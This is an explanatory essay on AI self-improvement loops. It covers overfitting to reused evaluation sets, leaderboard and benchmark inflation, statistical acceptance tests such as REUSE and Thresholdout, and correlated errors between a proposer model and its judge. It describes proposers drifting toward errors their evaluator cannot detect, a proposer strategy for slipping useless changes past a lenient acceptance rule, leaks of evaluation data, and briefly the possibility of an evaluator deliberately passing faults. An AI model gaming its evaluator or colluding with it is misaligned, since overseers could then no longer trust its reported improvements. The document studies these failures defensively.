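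The evidence is suggestive at best. In runs with 256 cases, the share of candidates that looked better than the current version fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% after the tenth, while the share that was better on held-out cases fell only from 50% to 16%. Most of the improvements that seem to have gone undetected were smaller than 1.8 points, about the precision of the held-out measurement. The share of candidates with larger improvements fell nearly as fast as the share that looked better.

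Lock-in may even protect a loop. In a small trial with 64 cases and three runs per condition, drawing new cases every round doubled the number of accepted changes but lowered the final gain from 21.3 to 14.4 points. If most proposals are harmful, each new draw gives one of them another chance to be accepted by luck. Three runs are too few to settle this, but the result is some evidence against assuming that fresh cases must lead to a better product.

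Stricter acceptance rules didn't rescue the loops either. Hu and Tang compared the greedy rule, which accepts anything that scores higher, with three others at 16 cases:

- A significance test at the 5% level cost 7 and 12 points of held-out gain on the two TREC settings.
- Choosing the winner on one half of the cases and confirming it on the other ended 1.6 points below greedy on average, a difference that could be chance.
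- A Bayesian rule, which discounts each gain according to how often proposals helped in a pilot run, ended 2.1 points below greedy, also within the range of chance.

On single decisions with fresh cases, the Bayesian rule beat greedy by 0.8 points, mostly by accepting less often (8% of the time instead of 44%). Over half of what it accepted was still harmful. Over a whole run, this kind of caution hurts performance if large real gains are available early. With the small model on TREC, the significance test accepted two rewrites in eight runs, while greedy accepted 22. This may not hold for larger evaluation sets, since a strict rule that Sun and colleagues tested on 2,000 and 10,000 cases barely reduced final performance.

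### Two widely used optimisers

The same overstatement appears in tools that developers already use. GEPA and MIPROv2 are programs that search for better instructions and pick the winner by its score on a validation set. Hu and Tang ran both with a newer 4-billion-parameter model and compared the gain on the validation set with the gain on their 600 held-out cases, again in points:

| Optimiser and starting point | Task | Validation cases | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
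|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one-sentence instruction | TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| | TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| | Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| | Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, already optimised instruction | TREC | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| | TREC | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, one-sentence instruction | TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| | TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| | Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
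| | Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With small validation sets, GEPA reported scores that were far too high, but the instructions it produced were no worse. Evaluating a candidate on 16 cases uses less of the budget, so from the one-sentence start GEPA could collect 91 candidate programs instead of nine, and the wider search seems to have made up for the less reliable scoring. MIPROv2 had essentially the same candidates in both conditions, and the larger set doubled its real gain on TREC. These figures concern the scores that the optimisers use internally. The criticism doesn't apply to the results that GEPA's developers published, which come from separate test sets.

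A developer can correct the self-reported gain, at least on average, with relatively few extra evaluations. On 64 cases that the loop had never used, Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the one in place after 19 rounds. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 cases uses to choose candidates. Over 151 such loops, the self-reported gain was 10.8 points too high on average, and the check removed that bias. For a single loop, the typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, while the average true gain was 6.2. So a check of this size can show that a method overstates its gains across many runs, but the owner of one loop often can't tell from it whether the product improved at all. Doubling the check to 128 cases reduces the error only to 4.4 points.

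### Published scores

Outsiders usually see one score per model, but not how many versions were tested to get it. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, ranks models on a scale like chess ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of companies test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. A model with a lead that size would win roughly 64% of direct comparisons. Tests on the real site also produced gains, even with identical or nearly identical versions.

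How much of such a gain is inflation depends on why the scores vary and which votes count. The best of ten independent draws lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so a gain of 100 points implies that the ten scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points. If that variation comes from real differences between versions, the company has found its best model and the score is deserved. If it comes from the luck of the votes, the score is inflated, and it stays inflated only if the votes from the private test count towards the published rating. Votes cast after the release would correct this inflation over time, but not an advantage in access to data. As quoted in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the 2025 analysis also found that the site showed proprietary models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer of them, which gave their makers more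 data for fitting models to its users' tastes.

Test cases can also leak into training data, which makes the score unreliable from the first query. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, was for a time the standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit which found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks. The audit also examined 138 tasks that models often failed, a little over a quarter of the set, and found that at least 59% of them, or about one-sixth of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. On such a task, a model that remembers the original repair may pass while a model that solves the problem properly may fail, so near the top of the scale a higher score could partly reflect better recall. Limiting feedback does not prevent this. Bertran and colleagues note that a model which memorised evaluation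 cases in training bypasses both of their restrictions, and they banned pretrained models where they saw that risk.

### What separates mild cases from severe ones

The number of cases explains most of the contrast between the two 2026 studies. The standard error of a comparison between two versions is √(v/n), where n is the number of cases and v is the variance per case, which grows with the share of answers that change. Hu and Tang measured values of v between roughly 0.03 and 0.2. That gives an error of 4 to 11 points on 16 cases, 1 to 3 points on 256, and about half a point or less on 5,000, the smallest evaluation set that Bertran and colleagues used for classification. Most of the changes their agents chose between had effects larger than the noise, whereas with 16 cases almost any change has an effect smaller than the noise.

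Noise in the grading adds to v. The winner's curse should therefore be worse with a judge model that marks the same answer differently on different days than it is on Hu and Tang's tasks, which have fixed answer keys.

The level of detail in feedback matters less than the theory might suggest. Agents that could read the evaluation cases overfitted even fairly large sets, whereas agents that saw only a score did not. But even very sparse feedback doesn't prevent inflation. In Hu and Tang's pre-registered loops, the proposer never saw a score, and the evaluation set only determined which version survived. Inflation still reached 13 to 20 points on 16 cases, because selection alone produces it.

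Inflation also depends on the supply of good proposals. When a 4-billion-parameter model started from a one-sentence instruction, its first rewrites brought nearly all of the final gain. On TREC that gain was 37 to 39 points, too large for chance to obscure. When the model started from a competent instruction, the reported gains from loops with 16 cases were 15 points on TREC and 12 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 points on TREC and +0.2 on Banking77. A loop's reported gains therefore tend to become less reliable as the product matures.

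The shop is in the middle. It has 500 questions and has tried 99 rewrites, close to the 80 candidates in one of Hu and Tang's runs. If its loop behaves like theirs and the judge makes no mistakes, inflation probably accounts for one to three points of the climb from 74% to 79%, and the rest is real improvement. Even then, many of the rewrites it accepted may be useless. In the 7-billion-parameter TREC runs with 256 cases, the final score was only 1.3 points too high, yet 16 of the 54 accepted changes had lowered held-out accuracy. Most of those drops were too small to measure reliably.

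## Can one test set safely guide many decisions?

The shop could end the adaptive dependence by testing every rewrite on new questions, but at 500 questions each, its 99 rewrites would need 49,500 questions with checked answers. Several methods let a loop reuse one evaluation set instead. They limit what the evaluator reveals, so that the counting argument above gives a usable bound. The evaluator also works within an *error budget*, a fixed limit (often 5%) on the probability of making even one mistake in the whole run. Every piece of feedback uses up part of that budget.

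### Confirming a score without showing it

Dwork and colleagues designed a program called Thresholdout for an analyst who may study a training set freely but can reach a held-out set only through the program. In the shop, these would be a set of development questions, which the agent can read, and a set of hidden questions. When the agent submits a page, Thresholdout takes these steps:

1. It computes the page's average score on both sets.
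2. It adds random noise to a fixed tolerance T, for example four points, and checks whether the two averages differ by more than that.
3. If they don't, it returns the development average, which the agent already knew.
4. If they do, it returns the hidden average plus some noise, and lowers a counter that started at B. When the counter reaches zero, it stops answering.

As long as a page doesn't overfit the development questions, the agent learns only that the two averages roughly agree.

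The noise keeps any single hidden question from having much influence on the answers. A program is ε-differentially private if replacing one case changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. Over a whole run, Thresholdout achieves ε = 2B/(σn), where n is the number of hidden questions and σ the scale of the noise. An agent that learns almost nothing about any one question can't fit its page closely to the set. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − β, all m answers lie within τ of the true averages until B pages have overfitted the development questions, provided that n is at least of the order

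B · ln(m/β) / τ².

The required test set size grows only logarithmically with the total number of queries, m, so harmless queries add almost nothing to it. Queries that expose overfitting add much more, because the required size grows in proportion to their number, B. A second version of the proof replaces B with roughly √B when B is large.

The constants make this guarantee impractical. For 1,000 queries, ten of which may overfit, and answers within five points with 95% confidence, the theorem as written requires about 70 million hidden cases. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and they used much looser ones in an experiment with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. A simulated analyst picked up to 500 attributes that correlated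 with the label in the same direction on both sets, and combined them into a classifier. The classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on the ordinary held-out set. With Thresholdout and a tolerance of four points, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the true accuracy. When 20 of the attributes had a weak real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The method can evidently work well beyond what the theorem covers, but this was one synthetic task with one simple analyst.

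### Showing only the best score so far

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed for competitions, displays only a record score. If a submission beats the displayed record by more than a fixed step η, the Ladder rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of η and displays it as the new record. Otherwise the displayed record stays the same. For example, with a step of two percentage points and a record of 74%, a submission that scores 75.5% leaves the record at 74%, and one that scores 76.7% raises it to 76%.

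This works because a record can rise by η at most about 1/η times. To write down all the feedback, it is enough to list which submissions set a record and what the record was. Blum and Hardt show that this takes about

(1/η + 2) · log₂(4k/η)

bits for k submissions. For 1,000 submissions and a step of five points, that is 358 bits, whereas full scores on 10,000 cases would take about 13,300. The counting argument then guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the displayed record is within 16 points of the best true quality so far. With full scores it guarantees only 68 points. A million submissions would raise the Ladder's figure only to 19 points.

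A smaller step gives a finer record but reveals more about the test set. With the best choice of step, the error is on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can achieve an error below the order of √(ln k / n), even if the contestants fix all their submissions in advance.

For practical use, they suggest setting the step to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They call this test heuristic because it ignores both the repeated testing and the dependence on earlier feedback. It still withstood the random-guessing attack on 4,000 labels, even after they adapted the attack to it. The attacker's final lead was no larger than the luckiest random sheet would have had on its own. Each new record makes the next one less likely, so the attacker collects only about ln k useful sheets from k random sheets. On 1,785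 real submissions to a photo-rating contest, the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's.

The guarantee covers one participant with one record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A self-improvement loop with ten parallel branches is like a participant with ten accounts if each branch has its own record and the branches share what they learn.

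The Ladder keeps the displayed score close to the true score, but it doesn't establish that each new record is an improvement. With a step of one standard error, a useless change has roughly a 15% chance of setting a new record.

### Accept or reject, and nothing more

A loop could reveal even less by returning only a yes or no. Dwork and colleagues analyse such a program, SparseValidate, which raises an alarm when a result fails validation. If at most three of 100 answers are alarms, there are only 166,751 possible sequences of answers, instead of 2¹⁰⁰. REUSE, which Sun and colleagues published in September 2026, applies this idea to promotion decisions in a self-improvement loop.

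In each round t, the proposer offers K candidates. REUSE compares each with the current version on the same n cases and reports to the proposer only which candidate it promoted, if any, withholding the scores and the results on individual cases. The proposer may use separate development data without restriction.

The comparison is a *paired sign test*, which ignores cases where the two versions get the same result. Suppose the current page and a candidate get different results on M cases, and the candidate is right on n₊ of them. If the candidate is no better than the current page, its probability of being right on each of these cases is at most one half. The p-value is therefore the chance of at least n₊ heads in M tosses of a fair coin. For example, if the candidate is right on 120 of 200 such cases, the p-value is about 0.003, and if it is right on 122, the p-value is about 0.001.

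REUSE has to decide how small the p-value must be. For a comparison in round t, after p earlier promotions, it allows an error probability of

δ(t, p) = α · w_t · v_p / [C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)],

where α is the error budget for the whole run, w_t = 1/(t(t + 1)) and v_p = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)). The weights w_t add up to 1 over all rounds, and the weights v_p add up to 1 over all possible numbers of promotions, so the run can continue indefinitely without exceeding the budget. The binomial coefficient C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds had a promotion. Each of those promotions could have gone to any of K candidates, which gives a factor K^p, and the last factor K covers the candidates in the current round. By default, half of δ goes to the sign test. The other half goes to a lower confidence bound on the size of the gain.

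To see why this count deals with adaptive dependence, suppose the proposer's random numbers, development data and starting version are fixed. Its next proposal then depends only on the decisions made so far, so one could draw the whole tree of possible runs before anyone collects the evaluation cases. Every comparison in the tree would then be an ordinary test of two versions that nobody had fitted to those cases.

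The run follows a single path through the tree, and the cases influence which one. But if no comparison anywhere in the tree goes wrong, the run is free of errors whichever path it takes. Round t has C(t − 1, p) · K^p histories with p promotions, and each history has K comparisons. The error probabilities of these comparisons add up to α · w_t · v_p, and the sum over all rounds and promotion counts is at most α. With α = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a real improvement, however clever the proposer is.

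### How large a gain can REUSE detect?

Sun and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest true gain that the test can detect:

Δ_min = √(2 · d · ln(2/δ) / n),

where d is the share of cases on which the two versions differ. Suppose α is 0.05, the proposer offers four candidates per round, and each differs from the current version on 10% of cases. In round 1, δ = 0.05 × ½ × ½ / 4 = 0.0031, and with 2,000 cases the formula gives 2.5 points. In round 10, after two promotions, there are 36 × 16 = 576 possible histories, δ falls to about 0.00000002, and the smallest detectable gain rises to 4.3 points.

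| Round | Earlier promotions | Possible histories | Detectable gain, 2,000 cases | Detectable gain, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 3.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 2 | 576 | 4.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 5 | 73 billion | 6.6 points | 2.9 points |

With 2,000 test cases, a candidate with exactly the gain in the table has roughly a 70% chance of passing in round 1, and about the same chance in round 10 after two promotions.

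These thresholds are high for the shop. With 500 questions and one rewrite per round, the detectable gain would be 4.5 points at the start and 7.4 points by round 99 if REUSE had promoted nothing until then. The shop's total gain was five points, spread over many rewrites, so REUSE would probably have rejected nearly all of them.

A less strict rule that still returned only decisions would be open to attack. Sun and colleagues describe a proposer that gives each candidate a small real improvement and a random feature with no effect on true quality. The evaluator promotes a candidate only if its random feature happens to do well on the evaluation set, so every promotion identifies a lucky feature. The proposer finally submits a candidate that only strengthens all the lucky features. Its true gain is zero, but it passes unless the required evidence has grown with each promotion about as fast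 as it does in REUSE. The proof covers a class of threshold rules with graded scores, not the exact pass/fail test above, but it does show that the growing thresholds are not just excess caution.

### What happened on forest data

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a patch of land. In each of 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed up to eight changes to a conventional classifier. They ran each method 30 times with an evaluation set of 2,000 cases and 30 times with one of 10,000. They measured the real gain on another 50,000 cases that no method could access. The table gives false promotions out of all promotions, and the average gain in points over the starting classifier.

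| Acceptance rule | False promotions, 2,000 cases | Real gain, 2,000 cases | False promotions, 10,000 cases | Real gain, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, if it scores higher | 75 of 390 | 7.0 | 71 of 426 | 7.2 |
| Same rule, but editing one of the four best versions so far | 89 of 429 | 6.7 | 59 of 410 | 6.9 |
| Significance test at 5% for each candidate | 4 of 193 | 6.5 | 3 of 243 | 7.2 |
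| Bonferroni correction for 1,600 tests | 0 of 38 | 2.4 | 0 of 194 | 6.9 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.0 | 0 of 177 | 7.2 |

REUSE made no false promotions and did not lower final performance. The simplest greedy rule did just as well in the end, though nearly a fifth of its promotions at 2,000 cases were false. Its worst promotion lowered performance by only 0.9 points, and later gains made up for such losses. REUSE therefore offers little to the owner of a loop like this one who cares only about final accuracy. This fits Hu and Tang's doubts about strict acceptance rules.

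The benefit of REUSE is that the owner can prove a minimum gain. REUSE adds up its lower confidence bounds, and it can also compare the latest version directly with the first, using a separate error budget. The direct comparison certified an average gain of 3.1 points with 2,000 cases and 5.3 with 10,000, using only the reused set. In all 60 runs, the certified gain was no larger than the measured one.

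REUSE's wide lead over Bonferroni at 2,000 cases appears to come from screening candidates before they reach the evaluation set, rather than from the counting of histories. The Bonferroni rule tested every candidate and gave each of the 1,600 possible comparisons the same error probability, 0.00003. REUSE first screened its drafts on 20,000 development cases and rarely consulted the evaluation set, about four times per run in a follow-up experiment. If only one screened candidate reaches the evaluation set, the first sign test may use an error probability of 0.006, 200 times as large. Sun and colleagues also ran a variant of REUSE that consulted the evaluation set in every round. It promoted 1.0 candidates per run at 2,000 cases and 3.3 at 10,000, fewer than Bonferroni's 1.3 and 6.5.

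So the advantage seems to come from the screening and the sparing use of the evaluation set. A Bonferroni rule behind the same screen might have done equally well, but the experiment did not test one. The Bonferroni rule it did test also made no false promotions, although its proposer saw all the scores and the correction doesn't allow for adaptive dependence. On this task, adaptive dependence was apparently too weak to cause false promotions under a strict test. REUSE's additional protection matters in theory, and perhaps against stronger proposers.

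The final test is still useful when the screen is poor. In ten more runs, Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 cases and let through any draft that looked even slightly better. REUSE rejected all nine submitted candidates that had no real gain, and none of its 47 promotions was false. Without the test, the loop made six false promotions.

### Fresh evidence for every decision

Other methods avoid counting histories by requiring new data. A Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own program only after proving that the change is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. In this method, SGM, the evaluator freezes a candidate, sets aside part of the error budget for it, and only then collects the evidence. Attempt k can receive δ/(k(k + 1)), where δ is now the budget for the whole run. Like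 REUSE, SGM then keeps the probability of ever accepting a useless change at or below δ. The guarantee assumes that the system can't modify its own evaluator and that each test is valid given everything that happened before, which fresh cases ensure. With a suitable test, the evaluator may also inspect the evidence as it arrives and stop early.

Using fresh questions for each attempt takes a lot of data. Suppose the shop wants an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain between pages that differ on 10% of questions. With an overall budget of 5%, ten attempts would take about 35,000 fresh questions in total, by a normal approximation. REUSE reaches a similar sensitivity in round 10 with one set of 10,000 questions.

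Wu and colleagues also allow the evaluator to draw cases at random from a fixed pool, returning each case after use. Once the candidate is frozen, new draws count as fresh evidence, but only about accuracy on that pool. If earlier feedback has fitted the candidate to the pool, the certificate can be valid even though the candidate hasn't improved on cases outside it. In the practical demonstration, SGM used cases from a fixed pool to test two changes to an image classifier, accepting one and rejecting the other. This shows that the procedure can run, but two attempts are too few to tell us much about its error rate.

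According to Sun and colleagues, PACE, an acceptance test that Shawn published in 2026, limits the chance of error for each decision separately. This makes it easier for good changes to pass, but some errors become likely over many decisions. The 5% test in the table above is Sun and colleagues' simplified imitation of PACE, and seven of its 436 promotions were false. They also point out that PACE and SGM both assume the candidate is independent of the data used to test it, which isn't true when a loop reuses its evaluation set.

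SIREN (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, the winner's curse in benchmarks that developers tune against. Correcting for it makes the winner's reported score more accurate, but doesn't by itself limit how often a loop keeps a useless change.

### Where the guarantees stop

A proposer that sees only decisions learns less from its failures. When REUSE rejects a rewrite, the agent can't tell whether the rewrite did harm or was a real improvement too small to detect. Bertran and colleagues found no loss from similarly sparse feedback, but their agents, like the proposer on Covertype, had plenty of other data to learn from. The shop would have to split its 500 questions between development and evaluation, and 500 is hardly enough for one of them. The thresholds also rise as the budget runs down. Wu and colleagues report that Feng and colleagues described the same problem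 in 2021 for medical prediction models, where good updates became harder to approve over time.

Bundling changes makes small gains easier to detect. If five changes each add one point and affect different questions, the bundle adds five points, while the smallest detectable gain grows only by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. But a bundle can pass even if one of its changes does harm.

The guarantees also apply only to the range of tasks the evaluator drew its cases from. On Covertype, a random split made the evaluation cases resemble the others. A shop that collected its questions in summer may certify an improvement that disappears at Christmas, when customers ask about gifts and exchanges. The calculations also assume that the cases are independent. Twenty questions from the same customer provide less evidence than twenty from different customers, so the true error probability would be higher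 than the stated one.

REUSE's guarantee fails if information from the evaluation set reaches the proposer by any other route. The agent might find scores in a log file, or a developer might read the failed cases and adjust the agent's instructions. The guarantee also fails if a second run uses the same cases and its designers know how the first one ended, because the starting version then depends on the evaluation set. For this reason, Wu and colleagues require the evaluator to record failed and interrupted attempts, and to continue the count after a restart. Even REUSE's running certificate must stay hidden from the proposer until the search is over.

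Even a small information leak can make a test less sensitive. Suppose the time an evaluation takes reveals one extra yes-or-no fact per round. The number of possible histories then doubles every round. For the test in the example with 2,000 cases to remain valid, its detectable gain would have to be 5.0 points instead of 4.3 in round 10, and 10.6 points instead of 6.6 in round 100. If nobody notices the leak, the test keeps the lower threshold and the stated 95% no longer holds.

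Finally, the theorem assumes the scoring rule is correct. Suppose the shop's judge misreads the "at most" rule, which matters for 4% of questions, and a rewrite makes the agent adopt the same misreading. True quality falls by four points, but on 2,000 questions the judge records 80 wins for the rewrite and no losses. The p-value is 2⁻⁸⁰, or about one in 10²⁴, small enough to pass REUSE's test in every row of the table of detectable gains, including round 100. The judge's systematic mistakes can therefore produce stronger statistical evidence than most real improvements do.

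## How can a proposer and its evaluator share an error unseen?

If the shop's agent and its judge both misread the "at most" rule, nothing in their daily work reveals the error. Agreement between the two models is good evidence of a correct answer only if their mistakes are unrelated, but the shop may rely on it because it has no answer key for its customers' everyday questions.

### What 91% agreement leaves open

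Suppose the proposer is wrong with probability pA and the evaluator with probability pB, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The general form of Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula for a joint error is

Pr(both wrong) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1 − pA) · pB(1 − pB)).

The first term is the chance of a joint error when the errors are independent. The second is what the correlation adds.

For example, two models might answer yes/no questions, each wrong 10% of the time, with ρ = 0.5. As before, both are wrong on 5.5% of the questions. Each is wrong alone on another 4.5%, so both are right on the remaining 85.5%. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong answers always match, and the models agree on 85.5 + 5.5 = 91% of the questions.

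An observer who sees only the 91%, and assumes independent and equally frequent errors, would solve (1 − e)² + e² = 0.91. She would infer that each model is wrong 4.7% of the time and that both are wrong on e² = 0.2% of questions. The true rate of joint errors is about 25 times as high. Watching the models answer more questions would only confirm the 91%, which fits many other combinations:

| Error rate of each model | Correlation of errors | Agreement | Both wrong |
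|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 0 | 91% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.50 | 91% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 91% | 15.5% |
| 30% | 0.79 | 91% | 25.5% |

Two models that are both wrong on 91% of the questions could also show 91% agreement. At least one model must be wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least 9%, but their agreement sets no useful upper limit on that sum. To find the joint error rate, the observer needs the models' actual error rates, which have to come from cases with independently established answers, such as anchors.

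Agreement between a proposer and its evaluator is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when the question has many possible answers, because unrelated mistakes then rarely coincide, but it is weak evidence if both models have the same reason for choosing a particular wrong answer.

### Why two systems make the same mistake

A proposer and its evaluator can share errors for several reasons, and a remedy for one often leaves the others in place. The most obvious is shared training data. If hundreds of web pages wrongly state that customers may return sale goods within 30 days, models from two rival companies can both learn the error. Using an evaluator from another company then helps only to the extent that it was trained on different text.

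Some questions are hard for any model. Working out a deadline that spans two public holidays takes several steps, so two models with no training text in common would still fail at it more often than at other tasks. But their wrong answers may well differ, and comparing the answers would then expose the errors.

When two systems misread a task in the same way, they answer a different question from the one the customer asked, and may answer it competently. The misreading can come from the text itself. If the terms of sale allow "14 days" without saying when the period starts, both models may count from the order date although the shop means the delivery date. Rewording the terms would fix this without changing either model.

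None of this requires contact between proposer and evaluator. A *coordinated error*, by contrast, is a shared error that a link between the two produces or reinforces, intentionally or not. Suppose the shop trains a cheaper judge on marks that the agent's own model assigned. The new judge also learns that model's mistakes, including ones peculiar to it that the judge would not have learned from web pages both were trained on. The judge and the agent will disagree less often, although neither has become more accurate.

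A proposer can also acquire an error through optimisation against its evaluator. If the judge tends to pass any answer that quotes a clause, even an irrelevant one, the loop will favour rewrites that add quotations, and the agent will end up making errors that the judge can't detect. These shared errors grow as the loop runs. The two systems could also coordinate deliberately, with the evaluator passing faults that it recognises.

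### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The Airbus A310 used two programs for its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Some engineers also proposed testing programs with little effort by running two versions on many inputs and accepting the output as correct wherever they agreed. Both uses assume that programs written separately will fail independently.

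*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports the 27-program experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite. Knight and Leveson ran the tests in 1984 and published the full results in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote the programs, each of which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

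Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when the computer rounds. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the programmer with the most experience of such systems made several of these shared faults. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused the faults, since they had revised it after an earlier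 experiment exposed its ambiguities.

Some proponents of N-version programming attacked Knight and Leveson's study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misstating what they had done. Their original conclusion was fairly modest. They had tested one small application, and voting might still work, though less well than the theory predicted. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three programs in the experiment, deciding by majority, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

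### Hard inputs and common causes

About a month before the full paper on the experiment appeared, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) published a theory of why separate programs fail together. It centres on what later authors call the difficulty function, θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. If two teams work without any contact, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

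Pr(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the prediction under independence. The second term is positive unless every input is equally hard, so even completely separate development produces correlated failures.

The example with 91% agreement could arise as follows. Suppose two questions in every eleven are tricky, and each model gets a tricky question wrong with probability 0.55, independently of the other, and gets every other question right. Each model is then wrong on 10% of all questions, and both are wrong on (2/11) × 0.55² = 5.5%. Their errors have a correlation of 0.5, although the models need not share any training data.

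Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to versions that come from different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative if what is hard for one method is easy for the other. Two such versions would fail together less often than independent ones. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming this in a real application, and conclude that engineers have to measure dependence. Bishop and van der Meulen measured it in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function* for more than six thousand programs written to one specification. However, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software.

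Reliability engineers often use a simpler number, the *beta factor*, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with its backup. A flood that disables both a pump and its spare is an example. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the idea to AI auditors. With probability γ, something the two systems share makes both of them miss a fault. Otherwise each misses it independently with probability q. Each system's total miss rate is therefore p = γ + (1 − γ)q, and

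β = γ/p.

This model can also reproduce the example. If γ is 5.3% and q is 5%, then β is 0.53, each system is wrong 10% of the time, and both are wrong together 5.5% of the time.

The two explanations fit the same pair of models but predict different benefits from hiring more evaluators. The table shows how often a wrong answer gets through if every evaluator has to accept it:

| Number of evaluators | Independent errors | Tricky questions | Common cause |
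|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.0001% | 0.5% | 5.3% |

A measured correlation of 0.5 between two models isn't enough to tell whether adding a third evaluator is worthwhile. If the errors come from tricky questions, more evaluators help, though far less than they would if their errors were independent. If the errors come from a common cause that also affects the new evaluators, adding more helps very little. In their calculations, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume, rather than measure, a β of 0.90 for an auditor from the same model family. They also acknowledge that the correlation is zero in their model for systems with no shared components, which contradicts the difficulty function.

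### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 attempts at the same specification. Forty-eight passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those then made no mistakes on a million inputs.

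On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The expected number is high mainly because one program failed 10,469 times, which makes the excess look smaller than in the students' result. The 17 programs written in Rust had 419 joint failures, compared with five expected under independence.

Most of the joint failures come from one mistake in geometry. The task asks for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models. In 146 pairs, the two programs were written in different languages and both had failures. In 81 of those pairs, they failed on exactly the same inputs. Only the programs from OpenAI's Codex had no failures. Ron and colleagues also found that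 the specification describes angles ambiguously, so a program that "fails" there may only implement a different reading from the reference program's.

Majority votes among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. Part of the improvement comes from outvoting the worst program, since the other 47 averaged only 173 failures. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because two programs with the same mistake outvote a correct third one.

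The main lesson of the software studies therefore carries over to AI: separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures, but voting can still help on average. Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A conventional program that fails on an input normally fails on it every time, while a language model may answer correctly on a second attempt, so some of its errors are easier to catch. However, the students' programs didn't adapt to each other, whereas a proposer in a loop shifts towards whatever its evaluator accepts, so an error correlation measured before the first round may be out of date by the tenth.

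Ghanem and Al-Bander consider the AI case strictly worse than the one the software engineers studied, because models share components by construction. Their argument is convincing for two agents built on one model. It applies less clearly to a judge, since checking an answer is a different task from producing one and may be hard in different cases. How often current models make the same mistakes has to be measured.

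### Why the usual warning signs stay silent

Disagreement can't reveal an error that the proposer and evaluator agree on. In the example, someone who rechecks every disagreement finds 45% of the proposer's errors, compared with 90% if the errors were independent. If the shop instead keeps only the agreed answers, for instance as training data, 6% of them are wrong, and all of those errors are shared. Asking the same judge to check the same answers again would uncover none of them. Knight and Leveson describe two earlier experiments with this flaw. The experimenters assumed that matching outputs were correct, so they could have overlooked any error the programs had in common.

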